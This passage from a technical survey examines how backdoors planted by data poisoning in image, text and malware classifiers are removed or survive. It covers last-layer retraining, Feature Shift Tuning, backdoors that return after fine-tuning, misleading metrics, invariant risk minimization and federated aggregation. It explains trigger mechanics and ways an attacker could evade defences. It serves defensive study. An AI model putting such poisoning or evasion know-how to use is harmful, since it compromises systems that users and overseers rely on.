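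It would not be difficult to collect more direct evidence by repeating the JTT experiments and recording, after every epoch of the first stage, how many poisons the network assigns to the attacker's label. The experiments would vary the share of poisons, their number, the pretraining and the regularization one at a time. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) has a similar design, varying the regularization, the network, the optimizer and the strength of a rare pattern, but it does not address JTT. If the explanation above is right, JTT's error set should contain nearly all the poisons at low poisoning rates and almost none at high ones. The ASR under JTT on Waterbirds was still rising at a rate of 2%, so the switch, if there is one, must come at a higher rate. Running JTT on the CIFAR-10 data of Li and colleagues, and ABL or PoE on the poisoned CelebA, would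 test the same prediction.

Another experiment worth running is PoE on poisoned Waterbirds, with enough poisons for the weak model to learn both the background and the trigger. The weak model would then have a low loss on poisoned landbirds and a high loss on real waterbirds on land, a separation that neither GEORGE nor EPIc achieved. The closest existing evidence is from Zhu and colleagues, who checked the rarest classes in a set of German traffic signs, each with less than 0.8% of the training images. Average accuracy on these classes was 88.5% with Trapping and Removing on poisoned data and 89.0% with ordinary training on clean data. But this may not hold for rare groups *within* a class, whose examples contradict a shortcut that the weak model is likely to learn along with the trigger.

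## Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining can help someone who receives a finished network, unlike methods such as group DRO and Trapping and Removing, which need control of the whole training run. A ResNet-18 turns an image into 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those features. Refitting only the last layer's weights takes little data and time, because the features stay fixed and the problem reduces to logistic regression.

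### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Take a held-out set that has group labels. Keep every example of its smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group.
3. Discard the network's last layer and fit a new one from scratch on this balanced set. An ℓ1 penalty, a cost on the absolute size of the weights, sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.
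4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten random balanced sets, and average the weights.

The data must be held out. Refitting the layer on images from the training set works much less well, probably because the network already classifies nearly all of those correctly, including the rare groups. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
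| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO, although it uses group labels only on the small held-out set.

The method assumes that ordinary training already learns the right features, and that the last layer merely gives too much weight to the wrong ones. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the usual Waterbirds images and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. They also trained a network on data in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. It scored 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94.0% on the grey ones.

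Those networks started from ImageNet features, which already help with birds. A second experiment used networks trained from scratch on two-part pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognize in the bottom half. When both halves always agreed with the label, the network relied completely on the top half and got 0% of the mismatched pictures right. Logistic regression on its features could still tell what was in the bottom half when it was a digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse with cars and trucks. When just 1% of the training pictures were mismatched, it could recognize the cars and trucks too.

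A backdoored network satisfies this premise almost by definition, because its high clean accuracy requires features that describe the ordinary content of an image well. Removing the trigger is the equivalent of using the grey background, and any successfully backdoored network passes that test. To remove a backdoor, last-layer retraining needs the stronger condition that the features still describe the content *while the trigger is present*.

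### Neurons that respond to both

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, questioned whether DFR's features meet that stronger requirement. They used skin-lesion photographs like those in the GEORGE tests. Only benign training images show a coloured patch, so the counterexample group, malignant images with a patch, was empty, as it is in a standard backdoor attack. They pasted patches into 60 malignant images to fill this group for retraining, and did the same for the test set.

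| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR helped the group that ERM had handled worst, but it made another group worse, and average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

DFR also set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero. Le and colleagues used activation maps to see which parts of the image activated individual neurons. Many of the discarded neurons responded to the patch or the edge of the image, and some of those that DFR kept responded only to the lesion. But DFR also kept neurons that responded to the lesion in images without a patch, which makes them look useful, and to the patch in images with one. Le and colleagues give examples of these neurons but do not count them, and they caution that activation maps can be inaccurate.

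The group accuracies also suggest that the patch still affects the prediction. After DFR, the model classified malignant lesions more accurately with a pasted patch than without one, and benign lesions more accurately with a real patch than without one. One possible reason is that pasted patches look different from real ones, so the kind of patch predicts the label. A defender who makes counterexamples with an inexact copy of a trigger would risk the same problem.

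### An example with two features

A small example shows when refitting the last layer can remove a backdoor. Suppose the frozen part of a network computes two features:

- c is 1 for images of the target class and −1 for all others, such as cats;
- t is 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if it does not.

The last layer computes the score s = w_c·c + w_t·t, and the probability of the target class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). After the attack, w_c = 3 and w_t = 6. A clean cat scores −3, which gives a target-class probability of 5%. A cat with the trigger scores 3, which gives 95%.

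With the logistic loss, each example pushes the trigger's weight, w_t, by (y − p)·t, where y is 1 if the label is the target class and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability of the target class, and t is the value of the trigger feature. DFR's balanced set would contain cats with the trigger that are correctly labelled "cat", and each would push w_t down by 0.95. Target-class images with the trigger push it up by only 0.0001, because the network already classifies them with near certainty. The weight falls until the two pushes are equal, at w_t = 0.

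A defender who doesn't know the trigger has only clean images, for which t is always 0. The gradient for w_t is then exactly zero, so more images or longer training won't change w_t. The backdoor can still fail indirectly if w_c grows beyond 6, but clean images are already classified well, so training on them does little to increase w_c.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including w_t, but it works slowly. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a decay constant of 0.0005, w_t takes about 2,800 steps to fall from 6 to 3, where the cat with the trigger reaches a score of zero. For 1,000 clean images in batches of 128, that is about 350 passes over the data. Training a new layer from scratch is much faster because the new w_t starts near zero, no clean image pushes it away, and an ℓ1 penalty sets it to exactly zero.

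All this assumes that the trigger has its own feature. The next table, which doesn't rely on this assumption, gives three sets of features that a cat with the trigger might have and the class that the network assigns to the cat under different last layers.

| Features of a cat with the trigger | Original layer | New layer, clean images only | New layer, with correctly labelled triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
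| c = −1, t = 1 | Target | Cat | Cat |
| c = 0.5, t = 1 | Target | Target | Cat |
| c = 1, t = 0 | Target | Target | Target |

In the second row, the trigger also changes c, so that the cat partly resembles the target class. A new layer with w_c = 3 and w_t = 0 gives the cat a score of 1.5 and still assigns it to the target class. Retraining on triggered images with correct labels would fix this by pushing w_t below −1.5. In the third row, the cat's features are identical to those of a real image of the target class. Any last layer gives both images the same score, so correcting the cat without misclassifying clean images of the target class requires changing the features.

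### Linear probing at high and low poisoning rates

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested last-layer retraining against backdoors they had planted in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained only the last layer on 1,000 clean images. This method, called linear probing, amounts to DFR without the counterexamples. They compared it with fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network on the same images.

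The experiments used four attacks: BadNets, which stamps a small checkerboard on the image; Blended, which mixes in a faint picture of Hello Kitty; SSBA, which adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image; and the label-consistent attack.

At high poisoning rates, linear probing worked. It brought the ASR below 5% for the first three attacks at rates of 10% and 20%, and for the label-consistent attack at 5%, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. At lower rates it failed. (SSBA at 0.5% had a fairly low ASR to begin with.) These are averages over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%:

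| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Linear probing | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| New random last layer, then fine-tuning the whole network | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| New random last layer, frozen; fine-tuning the rest | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Min and colleagues attribute this to how well the network's features separate poisoned images from clean ones. They used t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that similar points tend to stay close together. With the Blended attack at a 10% rate, the poisoned images formed their own cluster. At 1%, they were mixed in with the clean images of the target class, which Min and colleagues call entanglement. The difference is roughly that between the first and third rows of the two-feature example.

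The bottom row of the results supports their account. When the last layer is new, random and frozen, the network can classify clean images correctly only by changing its features. Training it this way removed most of the backdoors that linear probing had left intact, and the poisoned images then lay apart from the target class on the map. The label-consistent attack at 1% was an exception, with an ASR of 65%. Freezing the *original* last layer had much less effect, because the old weights held the features in place.

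The maps are weaker evidence because they cover only a few attacks, and two groups that overlap on a flat map may still be easy to separate with 512 features. It is unclear why linear probing works at high poisoning rates, at least if Min and colleagues started from the existing weights, as their description suggests. In the two-feature example, training on clean images doesn't change the trigger's weight. In a real network, though, a feature that responds to the trigger probably also responds a little to some clean images. With the large learning rates in these experiments (0.3 to 0.7), that weak response might be enough to change its weight.

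The effect of the poisoning rate is consistent with the results of ABL, which also detected the label-consistent poisons only at the higher of two rates. Poisoning more of the data seems to leave a more distinct trace, which makes the attack easier to undo.

### Feature Shift Tuning

Freezing a random last layer cost almost three points of clean accuracy. Feature Shift Tuning (FST), the method that Min and colleagues propose, trains the last layer too but pushes it away from its old weights:

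minimize over θ and w: (average loss on clean images) + α⟨w, w_old⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

Here θ stands for the parameters of the earlier layers, w for the weights of the last layer and w_old for the weights it had in the backdoored network. The inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ multiplies each new weight by the old one in the same position and adds up the results. The constraint fixes the length of w, so the inner product depends only on the angle between the two sets of weights and is smallest when they point in opposite directions. Without the constraint, training could lower the penalty forever by making w larger. The procedure is short:

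1. Replace the last layer with random weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean images. Change θ to reduce the classification loss, and change w to reduce the loss plus the penalty.
3. Rescale w to the length of w_old.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 10 to 15 epochs.

The penalty lowers the trigger's weight, which clean images can't do because they don't contain the trigger. In the two-feature example, with α = 0.2, it pushes that weight down with a strength of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 at every step. It also pushes w_c down, with a strength of 0.6. To keep classifying clean images correctly, the network has to move the features of the target class in a new direction. If the trigger still moves images in the old direction, it no longer raises the target class's score.

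However, the objective does not guarantee that the trigger's features stay where they were. If the early layers already represent a triggered cat much like an image of the target class, the later layers may shift the features of both together.

In the tests by Min and colleagues, the trigger did stay behind. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, FST lowered the average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. For the eight combinations used in the last table, the average ASR was 0.4%. FST worked with as few as 50 clean images. It was also effective against the attacks of Qi and colleagues, which include correctly labelled triggered images.

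FST did less well on two networks. On a VGG19, whose classifier has several layers, it failed when the penalty applied only to the last one. Extending the penalty to all of them brought the average ASR to 6.2%, though results varied widely between attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, FST lowered the average ASR of a pretrained vision transformer to 0.2% but also lowered its clean accuracy by 5.5 points. Replacing the last layer of the same transformer and fine-tuning the whole network, without the penalty, was enough to lower the ASR to 1.9%. A pretrained network's ability to recognize the target class may depend less on the trigger, which would agree with what Zhu and colleagues found about pretraining.

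### Later tests of Feature Shift Tuning

Two years later, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, reported that FST left a BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 100%. The setting should have been an easy one. The network was again a ResNet-18, the poisoning rate was 10%, where Min and colleagues had found that even linear probing works, and the defender had more clean data (5% of the training set instead of 2%). These are the attack success rates after FST in the two studies, all at a 10% poisoning rate:

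| Attack and dataset | Min and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 100% |
| BadNets, traffic signs | 0.03% | 100% |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 36.2% |
| Blended, traffic signs | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| WaNet, traffic signs | 0.02% | 0.01% |

For BadNets, Iwahana and colleagues used a small picture of a sunflower instead of a checkerboard, which may have made the backdoor harder to remove. Fine-Pruning, an older defence that removes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the network, also left the attack success rate at 100% on both datasets. But the trigger cannot fully explain the difference in results, because both studies used the same Hello Kitty picture at the same strength for the Blended attack.

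Iwahana and colleagues used the original values of α but do not report the number of epochs or the learning rate for FST. Too little training could explain the result on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. It is a less likely explanation for the traffic signs, where accuracy fell by 5.6 points and the backdoor still worked every time. The results call for some caution because they were comparing FST with their own method, although that method also had its worst result on the sunflower (10.9% on CIFAR-10). On a ResNet-50, FST left the sunflower with an ASR of 84.2%.

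A high poisoning rate does not guarantee that a backdoor is easy to remove. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report similar evidence for ordinary fine-tuning in *TARE*. They tested it against BadNets on CIFAR-10 in two setups and counted a backdoor as removed if the ASR was at most 5%. With the standard BackdoorBench code and a 10% poisoning rate, fine-tuning removed the backdoor in all 11 runs. In their own setup, with a slightly different network and a 5% poisoning rate, it removed the backdoor in one of eight runs.

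Malware classifiers are a harder test. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, studied networks that label program files as harmless or malicious. The attacker wants malicious files with the trigger to pass as harmless. The defender had 10% of the training data to fine-tune with, far more than in the image experiments. These are the attack success rates at four poisoning rates on two datasets, EMBER (Windows programs) and AndroZoo (Android apps):

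| Dataset and poisoning rate | No defence | Linear probing | Frozen random last layer | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| EMBER, 1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| EMBER, 2% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| EMBER, 5% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| AndroZoo, 0.5% | 82.9% | 98.7% | 70.4% | 81.1% |
| AndroZoo, 1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
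| AndroZoo, 2% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| AndroZoo, 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 56.1% | 1.9% |

On AndroZoo, FST failed at the two lower rates and worked at the two higher ones, much as the entanglement account would suggest. On EMBER, no method in the table worked at any rate, possibly because of how the attacker builds the trigger. The trigger combines file properties chosen to be typical of *harmless* programs, so they are good evidence for the target class. That would put the attack in the third row of the two-feature example. Because the network already uses these properties, moving the features of harmless files might well move the trigger too.

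Nguyen and colleagues' proposed method did better on EMBER, with an ASR between 15% and 18%. It identifies neurons that seem important to the backdoor and, in every other round of fine-tuning, changes them in the direction that *increases* the loss. Clean accuracy fell by about 2.5 points, which is a large drop for a malware detector because it has to process many harmless files.

### Backdoors that return

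A network can still have a backdoor even if its ASR is low immediately after a repair. Iwahana and colleagues found an example while testing variants of their method on a traffic-sign network with the sunflower backdoor. They pruned the neurons that seemed to respond most to the trigger, and the ASR fell from 100% to 0.3%. They then fine-tuned the pruned network on clean images, as many defences do to restore accuracy, and the ASR rose back to 98.8%.

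None of those images contained a sunflower, so the network cannot have learned the trigger from them. The likely explanation is that the earlier layers still detected the sunflower, that pruning had only cut their connection to the target class, and that fine-tuning restored this connection along with the others the class needs. For WaNet on the same dataset, however, fine-tuning after pruning lowered the ASR from 70.0% to 47.0%.

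Min and colleagues saw a milder form of this on traffic signs. When they replaced the last layer with random weights and fine-tuned on clean images, the ASR first fell and then rose again with more epochs, whether or not they froze the new layer. With FST, the ASR stayed low. Nguyen and colleagues also report that malware classifiers often returned to the backdoored behaviour during fine-tuning on clean data, so they add random noise to the weights beforehand to make this less likely.

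An attacker with further access to the model could speed up the process. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of repaired networks. One found that networks with a low attack success rate after repair could quickly regain the backdoor, and the other found that suppressed backdoors remained dormant and could become active again.

People often fine-tune a repaired model again, for example to adapt it to a new task. A useful test would therefore measure the attack success rate (ASR) again after further training on clean data, and also after training on a few poisoned examples. It would also include a network that never had a backdoor. If that network learns the trigger just as quickly from the same examples, quick relearning by the repaired network shows only that the trigger is easy to learn.

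### What the usual measurements leave out

Some studies combine the ASR and clean accuracy in a single score, the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing gets a DER of 50%. FST got 49.9% when it failed completely against the sunflower on CIFAR-10. Its average over six attacks was a respectable-looking 79.8%, although two of the six backdoors still worked at least 80% of the time. Average DER is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, which is what an attacker will look for.

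Clean accuracy is also an average, so it can hide damage, just as average accuracy does on Waterbirds. Song and colleagues used a defence called D3 to repair a network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Both of the usual measures improved, with the ASR falling to 0.05% and clean accuracy rising by 0.7 points, but in each of three repetitions at least one class lost 24 points or more of accuracy.

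If accuracy falls by 25 points in one of 100 equally large classes, the average falls by only a quarter of a point, and small gains in other classes can more than offset that. Song and colleagues found such losses across several attacks, defences and networks. The affected classes varied from case to case and were not always the attacker's target class, so checking only the target class is not enough. Song and colleagues recommend comparing every class before and after the repair. That comparison would still miss losses in a rare group within a class, such as waterbirds on land, which is the kind of group that EPIc harmed.

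A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret because the same procedure might harm a network that has no backdoor. Xu and colleagues measured this by training a twin of each backdoored network with the same settings and at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor. Of the eight defences they applied to both networks, seven lowered the twins' accuracy, by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.7 points (I-BAU). The eighth, ABL, ruined most of the twins. I-BAU lowered accuracy more in the twins than in the backdoored networks, so its reported accuracy loss is weak evidence about the backdoor.

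Some defences appear to *improve* accuracy because of how the networks were first trained. For three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, including WaNet, the standard settings never lower the learning rate during training. The resulting networks are less accurate than they could be, so later fine-tuning tends to help them. Under these settings, the WaNet twins gained 1.8 points on average from three defences based on fine-tuning. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, the twins lost 0.8 points instead. Giving BadNets the WaNet schedule turned a loss of 0.5 points into a gain of 2.1.

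Min and colleagues' results show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, FST raised clean accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points in all three of their WaNet tests and lowered it for every other attack. They had trained the WaNet networks with a smaller learning rate, and these networks started at about 91% clean accuracy, compared with 94% or 95% for the others. The gain therefore probably comes from the initial training and isn't evidence that removing a backdoor improves a network.

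The choice of tests also limits the evidence. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on the full ImageNet. Few papers covered clean-label attacks, and almost none covered an attacker who knows the defence and plans around it. Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's success varied substantially with the dataset, network and attack.

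By these standards, the original tests of FST were fairly thorough. They covered four datasets, two clean-label attacks, low poisoning rates and several attacks designed to keep poisoned and clean features close together. But none of the attacks was designed specifically to evade FST's penalty. An attacker trying to do so could build a trigger from features that the model needs to recognize the target class, as the attack on EMBER may already do by accident.

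## Training for predictions that hold across data sources

Most of the methods described so far pool all the training data. Invariance objectives also use the source, or environment, of each example and favour features that predict the label equally well in every environment. This seems promising against backdoors, because an attacker may be able to poison one source but not the rest.

### Invariant risk minimization

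The best-known objective of this kind is invariant risk minimization (IRM), from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It splits a network into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be an optimal classifier on Φ in every environment

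For the usual losses, the constraint means that a feature value h must have the same expected label, E[y | Φ(x) = h], in every environment where h occurs. The constraint does not apply to feature values that occur in only one environment, which matters a great deal for backdoors.

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on coloured digits. The label is 1 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0 for the digits 0 to 4, except that they flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green, with red standing for label 1. The colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. This table gives the probability that the label is 1:

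| Known features | 80% environment | 90% environment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Digit from 5 to 9, red | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Digit from 5 to 9, green | 42.9% | 25.0% |
| Digit from 5 to 9, colour unknown | 75.0% | 75.0% |

A classifier that uses the colour would need different probabilities in the two environments, so it cannot be optimal in both. IRM therefore has to discard the colour and use only the digit.

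ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A classifier that uses only the digit can reach at most 75%. Minimizing the loss in the worst environment, as group DRO would, doesn't solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses, and any such average favours colour because it is the better predictor in both training environments.

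### The gradient penalty

The exact constraint is hard to optimize, so in practice IRM uses a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero if slightly scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

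On the coloured digits, with labels 1 and −1 and the loss ½(prediction − label)², a network that uses only the colour predicts c for red and −c for green. The derivative is c(c − 0.6) in the 80% environment and c(c − 0.8) in the 90% environment. ERM gives c = 0.7, which is too confident in the first environment (derivative 0.07) and not confident enough in the second (−0.07). A network that uses only the digit can predict ±0.5, which makes the derivative zero in both. The total loss is 0.51 for the colour network and 0.75 for the digit network, so λ must be about 25 before the penalty outweighs this difference.

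Checking only the scale leaves a loophole. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, changed the example so that only 10% of the labels disagree with the digit, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. They then computed the loss in a test environment where the colour agrees only 10% of the time. It was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the version that checks only the scale. That version was too confident when digit and colour agreed and not confident enough when they disagreed, and in both training environments the two errors cancelled out. (All three predictors assign the same classes in this example and differ only in their confidence.)

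Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found more general limits. In a linear model, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the predictor the user wants.

Their result for non-linear models is more relevant to backdoors. They construct a predictor that uses only the genuine features on inputs near the training data, but also uses the spurious features on all other inputs. It matches the ideal predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, so its penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different test environment, it behaves like the ERM predictor on nearly every input, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is almost always wrong. Similarly, a backdoored network behaves normally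 on ordinary inputs and switches to another rule when the trigger is present. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that their predictor exists, but not that training would find it.

Kamath and colleagues note that some researchers have argued IRM can beat ERM only if the environments overlap substantially. A clean source and a poisoned source don't overlap on the inputs that matter for removing the backdoor, because only the poisoned source contains the trigger.

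### One poisoned source and one clean source

A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that ran IRM on backdoored data. What follows is a derivation from IRM's definition.

The 50,000 images in the earlier ten-class example could be split between two sources, A and B, each with 2,500 images per class. The attacker can change only source A, where they stamp the trigger on 500 images from classes 1 to 9 and label them class 0. Source B contains no triggers.

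The backdoored rule outputs class 0 for any image with the trigger and otherwise classifies by content. It makes no errors in source A, where it agrees with the attacker's labels, or in source B, where no image has the trigger. A classifier without errors is optimal, so the backdoored rule satisfies IRM's constraint in both sources. It would violate the constraint only if source B contained triggered images labeled as other classes.

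The result doesn't depend on how the network represents the trigger. If the network has a separate feature for the trigger, that feature is active only in source A. If it instead gives a triggered cat the same features as an image of class 0, those features occur with label 0 in both sources.

The defender wants a clean network, one that uses only the content of the image, but such a network violates the constraint. In source A, 500 of the 22,500 images that show classes 1 to 9 have the label 0. If the network ignores the trigger, its best prediction for a cat therefore gives class 0 a probability of about 2.2% in source A and 0% in source B. Exact IRM rules out the clean network and permits the backdoored one. The practical penalty for such a small mismatch is small, but the ordinary loss also favours the backdoored network because that network makes fewer errors.

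IRM fails here because a dirty-label attack breaks one of its assumptions. Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments to differ in many ways, but they require the expected label given its direct causes to be the same in all of them. The attack violates this requirement when a cat is labeled "cat" in source B and "class 0" in source A.

Liu and colleagues point out that the relation between trigger and label differs between the poisoned data and the real world. But IRM can only compare environments in the training data, and the defender has no labelled examples of triggered inputs from the real world.

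### When other sources contain the trigger

The outcome changes with what source B contains. In this table, "allowed" means that the rule satisfies IRM's exact constraint:

| Source A | Source B | Backdoored rule | Content-only rule | Result of IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 triggered images, wrongly labelled class 0 | No triggers | Allowed, no errors | Not allowed | Backdoor |
| Same | Poisoned in the same way | Allowed, no errors | Allowed, 2% errors | Backdoor |
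| Same | 500 triggered images of classes 1 to 9, correct labels | Not allowed | Not allowed | Undecided on triggered images |
| 500 triggered images of class 0, correct labels | 500 triggered images of classes 1 to 9, correct labels | Not allowed | Allowed, no errors | No backdoor |

If the attacker poisons both sources equally, the trigger predicts the target label perfectly in both. By IRM's definition, that is a stable relation worth keeping. The same happens if the defender has a single poisoned dataset and splits it at random, because both halves will contain their share of the poisons. Arjovsky and colleagues make the general point that random subsets do not provide useful environments. (Methods that infer the environments from the data instead face a separate difficulty, which the next section covers.)

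In the third case, source B labels triggered images correctly, but IRM has no way to identify which source has the wrong labels. Here class 0 is coded as 1 and the other classes as −1, and v is the prediction for a triggered image of another class. If the network gets everything else right, the derivative in the penalty is proportional to v(v − 1) in source A and v(v + 1) in source B. Only v = 0 makes both zero, so the prediction is halfway between the attacker's label and the other classes. Group DRO had the same 50% outcome when the defender added correctly labelled triggered images.

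More honest sources would help ERM more than IRM. If one source were poisoned and nine others each contained as many triggered images with correct labels, ERM would give the attacker's label a probability of 10%. A strong IRM penalty would push this back towards 50%, since v = 0 is still the only value with no penalty.

IRM works as intended only in the last case, where all labels are correct and the trigger appears with class 0 in one source and with different classes in the other. But ERM would also favour the content-only rule, because it is the only rule in the table that makes zero errors. IRM's advantage over ERM should be larger when the content predicts the label imperfectly, as in the coloured digits. If source B had no triggers in this clean-label case, IRM would allow both rules and neither would make errors, so IRM would not favour either.

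A direct test would need little compute: add a white patch to 1% of the images in one of the two coloured-digit environments, give those images the target label, and measure the ASR under IRM and ERM. Repeating the test with correctly labelled patched digits added to the other environment would cover the third case.

### Making the missing examples

A defender who knows the trigger and has clean data can produce the missing examples by stamping the trigger on clean inputs. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, do this for text classifiers, using either a known trigger or one that the defender has reconstructed. Instead of comparing sources, they compare each clean text with a copy that contains the trigger. They fine-tune the backdoored model to minimize the sum of four terms, the last three of which have adjustable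 weights:

- the ordinary classification loss on the clean texts;
- the difference between the model's predictions on the two copies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in both directions;
- the angle between the two copies' internal representations, measured by cosine similarity;
- the squared distance between the new parameters and the original ones, which limits damage to the rest of the model.

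The second term avoids a side effect of methods such as ABL that raise the loss on poisoned examples. Raising that loss lowers the score of the target label and raises the scores of all the others, so the trigger can end up causing the model to predict a different wrong label. If the predictions match on the copies with and without the trigger, the trigger can't shift the model toward any label. When the KL divergence for a pair is at most ε, adding the trigger changes the probability of any label by at most √(ε/2), which is 10 percentage points for ε = 0.02.

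Chapagain and colleagues report that their method classified more triggered texts correctly than existing methods. They caution that the argument covers only the triggers the defender trains on. So the method solves the empty-group problem only for a defender who already has a good idea of what the trigger is.

### Agreement between updates

IRM accepts a rule as long as no source contradicts it. A different notion of invariance is to accept a *change to the network* only if most sources support it. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, first posted in 2022, apply this idea to federated learning, where each worker sends the server an update with a proposed change for every parameter. FedAvg would average these updates. The Invariant Aggregator combines them differently:

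1. For each parameter, count how many workers propose to raise it and how many propose to lower it. Divide the difference by the number of workers.
2. If the result is not above a threshold τ, leave this parameter unchanged in this round. This step is called the AND-mask.
3. For every other parameter, sort the proposed changes and discard a share α of them at each end.
4. Average the remaining changes (a trimmed mean) and apply the result.

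Suppose there are 20 workers, 4 of them malicious, with τ = 0.2 and α = 0.25, the settings that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. This table shows the change to two invented parameters under each part of the method:

| Proposed changes | Average | Average with mask | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 honest: +0.01; 4 malicious: −1 | −0.192 | −0.192 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
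| 9 honest: −0.01; 7 honest: +0.01; 4 malicious: +1 | +0.199 | 0 | +0.002 | 0 |

In the first row, the honest workers agree, so the mask lets the parameter change, and trimming is needed to remove the four extreme values. In the second row, the honest workers are divided, and the mask prevents the malicious ones from determining the result, which they could otherwise do even after trimming.

The second row is the typical situation with a backdoor. Honest workers have no triggered inputs, so parameters that serve only the trigger hardly affect their loss, and the changes they propose to those parameters are small and mostly noise. An attacker can exploit this with an edge-case attack, which uses inputs that honest workers are very unlikely to have. When the other sources contain no triggered inputs, IRM has no data that contradicts the backdoor, whereas the Invariant Aggregator treats the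 backdoor as lacking support.

Examining each parameter separately also matters. In one malicious update to a ResNet-18, only 747 of about 11.7 million values were larger than 0.01. When Wang and colleagues kept the 1,000 largest values and copied the rest from an honest worker's update, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.983 with the honest update, and the attack lost less than 4% of its effect. A defence that compares whole updates would have great difficulty telling the two apart.

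### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem concerns a single parameter that the honest workers should move one way and the attacker wants to move the other way. Noise in training flips the sign of each honest worker's proposed change with probability at most p. Let N be the number of workers and N′ the number of malicious ones. The parameter can move in the attacker's direction only if at least this many honest workers have flipped signs:

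- trimmed mean alone: αN − N′ + 1
- trimmed mean with mask: (1 + τ)N/2 − N′ + 1

The theorem sets τ = 1 − 2α. With 20 workers, 4 of them malicious, and α = 0.25, it takes 2 flips without the mask and 12 with it. If the honest workers' signs are coin tosses (p = 0.5), at least 2 of 16 flip in almost every round, but at least 12 flip in only 3.8% of rounds. These figures use the binomial distribution. The paper's formulas omit the binomial coefficients and can give probabilities above 1, but the required numbers of flips are correct.

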